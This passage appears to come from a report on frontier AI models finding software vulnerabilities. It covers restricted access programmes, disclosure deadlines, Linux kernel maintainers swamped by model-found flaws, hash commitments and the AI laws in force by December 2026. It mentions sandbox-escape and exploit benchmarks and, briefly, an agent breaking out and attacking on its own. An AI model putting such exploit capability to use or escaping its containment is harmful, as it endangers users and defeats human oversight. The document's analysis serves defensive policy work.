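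That government can also withdraw a model from everyone. According to a notice linked from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), an export-control directive suspended all access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now offers successors to both, but a power company that had built its defences around either model would have had to manage without it.

### The case for a small circle

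Anthropic began Project Glasswing, its programme for important software, in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In June it announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. They reportedly include NATO and Samsung (9to5Mac, 2026). Anthropic chose organisations for which losing control of their code would be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Existing members now move into Specialized Access.

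Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, so the most important defenders should get a head start. In about a month, the partners found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. When the partners fix shared software such as Linux, people outside the programme benefit because they can install the same fixes.

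But the benefit extends only to shared software. Nobody in the programme is likely to check the tax system that a small government wrote for itself, or how it configured its containers. In June, when about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them. Opening Defense Access to individuals partly met that need. OpenAI also offers subsidised access to critical infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, although its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* does not guarantee applicants money or access to a model.

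Vetting people before helping them with exploits seems justified while the best models are well ahead of anything an attacker can download. But defenders who are left out lose more than it may appear. OpenAI's kernel agents needed working exploits to pick the serious flaws out of thousands of candidates, and a defender without that help has to sort a similar list by hand. Unexplained refusals are harder to justify. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed verification or give details of the checks, so an honest applicant with unusual documents may never learn what to correct. Anthropic at least lets people reapply after seven days.

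### Publishing tests and techniques

AISI's release of tasks from SandboxEscapeBench was easy to justify. Each weakness in the released tasks already had a public exploit, so an attacker learns little from them. Outsiders can rerun these tasks on a new model and check the published results, which they can't do for the tasks that AISI kept private.

OpenAI faced a harder choice over the ten new exploitation techniques from its kernel project. A fix removes one flaw, but a technique can work with many flaws until the kernel's developers add a mitigation against it. Publishing the techniques could have helped anyone who already knew of an unfixed flaw, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons. But without the details, readers can't judge how new or general the techniques are, and people who design mitigations can't work on stopping them. OpenAI could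 reduce both problems by giving the kernel's developers the details privately and setting a publication date.

The security expert Bruce Schneier has complained about this kind of secrecy. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had reported many flaws but almost none had a fix, and he objected that the company released no details and asked people to trust it.

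Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, which lets readers check some of its claims later. A hash is a fixed-length string calculated from the text. There is no practical way to recover the text from it, and changing a single letter produces a different hash. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the text, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the original hash. A match shows that nobody has changed the text since the hash appeared. It doesn't show that the flaw is real, that a model found it, or that nobody had found it before. The dates in the list come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash's first appearance, so relying on a date requires a saved copy of the list.

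VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, noticed several flaws in the published entries whose fixes seemed to predate Anthropic's reports. It compares them to a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, for which the security company AISLE had supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the problem. A count of the flaws a model finds therefore includes some that others also found.

Testers could also publish a hash of each private task before the first run and reveal the tasks once they stop using them. Readers could then confirm that nobody had replaced a hard task with an easier one after seeing the results.

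### Coordinated disclosure under strain

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes. The usual limit is 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one arrives sooner. The delay keeps the flaw from attackers who haven't found it themselves, and the deadline puts some pressure on slow maintainers.

A test of a model's ability can start this process by accident. During OpenAI's safety tests, GPT-5.5 found a Firefox flaw that Mozilla fixed two days before the Pwn2Own Berlin contest. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) claims that the fix led five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw. If so, several teams had probably found the same flaw. A contract for a test on current software should name the person who will report any new flaws.

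The process works only if maintainers have time to read the reports. InfoQ (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who had found several kernel flaws with Claude, held back several hundred more kernel crashes because he hadn't had time to check them. The kernel's security list went from receiving two or three reports a week to five to ten a day by spring 2026, according to daily.dev's summary of the same article. That is more than a tenfold increase. The maintainers confirmed that the reports had become mostly legitimate.

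Reports of real flaws can still waste a maintainer's time. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, called the private list where researchers report bugs "almost entirely unmanageable", largely because of duplicates. Tom's Hardware explains that researchers run the same tools on the same code and can't see one another's reports. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers using such tools often find the same bug on the same day.

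Torvalds concluded that these bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", and that handling them privately only hides the duplicates. According to HEAL Security, the kernel's developers now reserve the private list for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit, cross a clear security boundary and affect many properly configured systems. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports that Torvalds wants researchers to contribute fixes instead of only reporting bugs, and that similar floods of reports led projects such as the file-transfer tool curl to close or restrict the programmes that paid for them.

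His argument is convincing for bugs that any common tool can find. It should apply less to flaws that took an unreleased model and more than a million dollars to find, but many of those weren't secret. When OpenAI's ten-day exercise ended, people were already reporting or discussing 299 of the 948 flaws it found in public. Public discussion saves duplicate work, but attackers also learn from it about flaws that users can't yet fix.

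The main kernel also had fixes for 61 of the flaws by then. If that pace held, fixing the other 887 would take nearly five months, well over the usual 90 days. The maintainers may go faster with OpenAI's reports and draft fixes, or slower if the first 61 were the easy ones. Infobae reports that OpenAI is sending the remaining reports gradually and started with the most serious, as the kernel community suggested.

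Anthropic's figures cover a longer period and many more projects. The May numbers come from an Openwall message (2026) that quotes the company's dashboard, and the November numbers come from the dashboard itself.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

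Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about six and a half reports for every fix it knew of. Not all the difference is backlog, because some reports are mistaken, some maintainers decide a bug isn't worth fixing, and Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes. Still, the number of unresolved reports almost tripled.

More checking would spare the maintainers some work, but it is slow. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers, 3,225, or 63%, had not been through this outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding before the company reports it. That is hard to reconcile with the 63% figure unless Anthropic's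 own staff checked most of the reports that skipped outside review.

### Extra hands and shorter deadlines

LWN, a news site about Linux, warns that funding alone won't be enough, because more reports mean more work for people who are already overburdened. Through Patch the Planet, launched in June 2026, OpenAI tries to supply skilled labour as well. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits ask a project's maintainers what help they want. They then reproduce each suspected flaw, remove duplicates, correct the severity rating, and write fixes and tests. The maintainers decide which fixes to use and how to disclose the flaws. They also receive ChatGPT subscriptions and credits for running OpenAI's models.

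The first projects included Python, the Go programming language and curl. By the time of the announcement, the engineers had found hundreds of security issues across 19 projects, and the maintainers had accepted dozens of fixes. This is probably the most useful help on offer, but it will be hard to expand. Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the first round, and Anthropic alone has reported flaws to 680 projects.

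Companies can fix flaws in commercial software faster when they find them in their own code. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its scanning tool had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic is nevertheless shortening its disclosure deadlines. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is of high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a fix is out. The target is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. The 90-day deadline still applies to flaws reported before January.

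A shorter deadline makes sense if other people are likely to find the same flaw within days, since secrecy then protects users less. But it also gives overloaded maintainers less time. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. Thirty days should be enough for one flaw, but perhaps not for the last of fifty that arrive together. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days, and Anthropic says it won't send a project large numbers of reports without first trying to agree on a pace. Pacing may help more than the extension, but anyone else who finds a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue can still exploit it.

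### From a fix to users' machines

A fix in the main version of the kernel doesn't protect a machine until that machine is running it. Distributors such as Ubuntu have to include the fix in their own packages, and administrators have to install it and usually restart the machine. Anthropic warns that the fixes it counted may not be widely installed.

People disagree about who is responsible for that delay. In a discussion on Brian Lovin's site, anonymous commenters argued about a kernel flaw whose details became public after the main kernel had a fix but before the distributions did. One suspected that the disclosure was timed to promote an AI tool. Another replied that distributions would have been safe if they had followed kernel updates more closely. Both could be right, and users whose distributor was late were exposed in either case.

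A public fix can also lead an attacker to the flaw. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a fix before it publishes the full technical details, but anyone can read the changed code of an open-source program immediately. The ExploitBench results showed that a strong model can sometimes build a working exploit from a description and the fix. Delaying the details therefore protects users less than it did when only experts could work from the fix alone.

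According to Help Net Security, OpenAI advises administrators to treat an ordinary account on a system without the latest fixes as equivalent to root when the attacker has ample resources. The company has a commercial interest in describing its models as powerful, but the benchmark results on published flaws support the warning. Administrators who can't install kernel fixes within days should at least keep untrusted users and agents in separate virtual machines.

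### What the law requires in December 2026

The access tiers and disclosure deadlines are company policies, which OpenAI and Anthropic can change when they like. Some duties to test models and report incidents are binding, though none mentions privilege escalation or container escape.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the most direct duty to test models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including through documented adversarial testing, reduce any risks found, secure the model and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching them since August 2026. An escape that causes no harm outside the test would not normally count as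 a serious incident, because the definition requires harm such as injury, major property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure.

The EU's code of practice for these models is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show how they comply with the Act. Under the code, signatories must assess the risk from offensive cyber capability and should generally involve independent evaluators. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements but can do so another way.

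California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can hold a company to thresholds it chose voluntarily. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law doesn't require an outside audit.

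Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This could include an agent that breaks out and attacks on its own. It doesn't cover a person directing a model to write kernel exploits, which is the danger most privilege-escalation tests address.

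New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The UK had passed no comparable law by autumn 2026, and developers give AISI access to their models by voluntary agreement. The isolation practices that three US agencies published in October are also voluntary. A client who needs a particular escape test, or the right to have someone else repeat it, still has to negotiate that into the contract.
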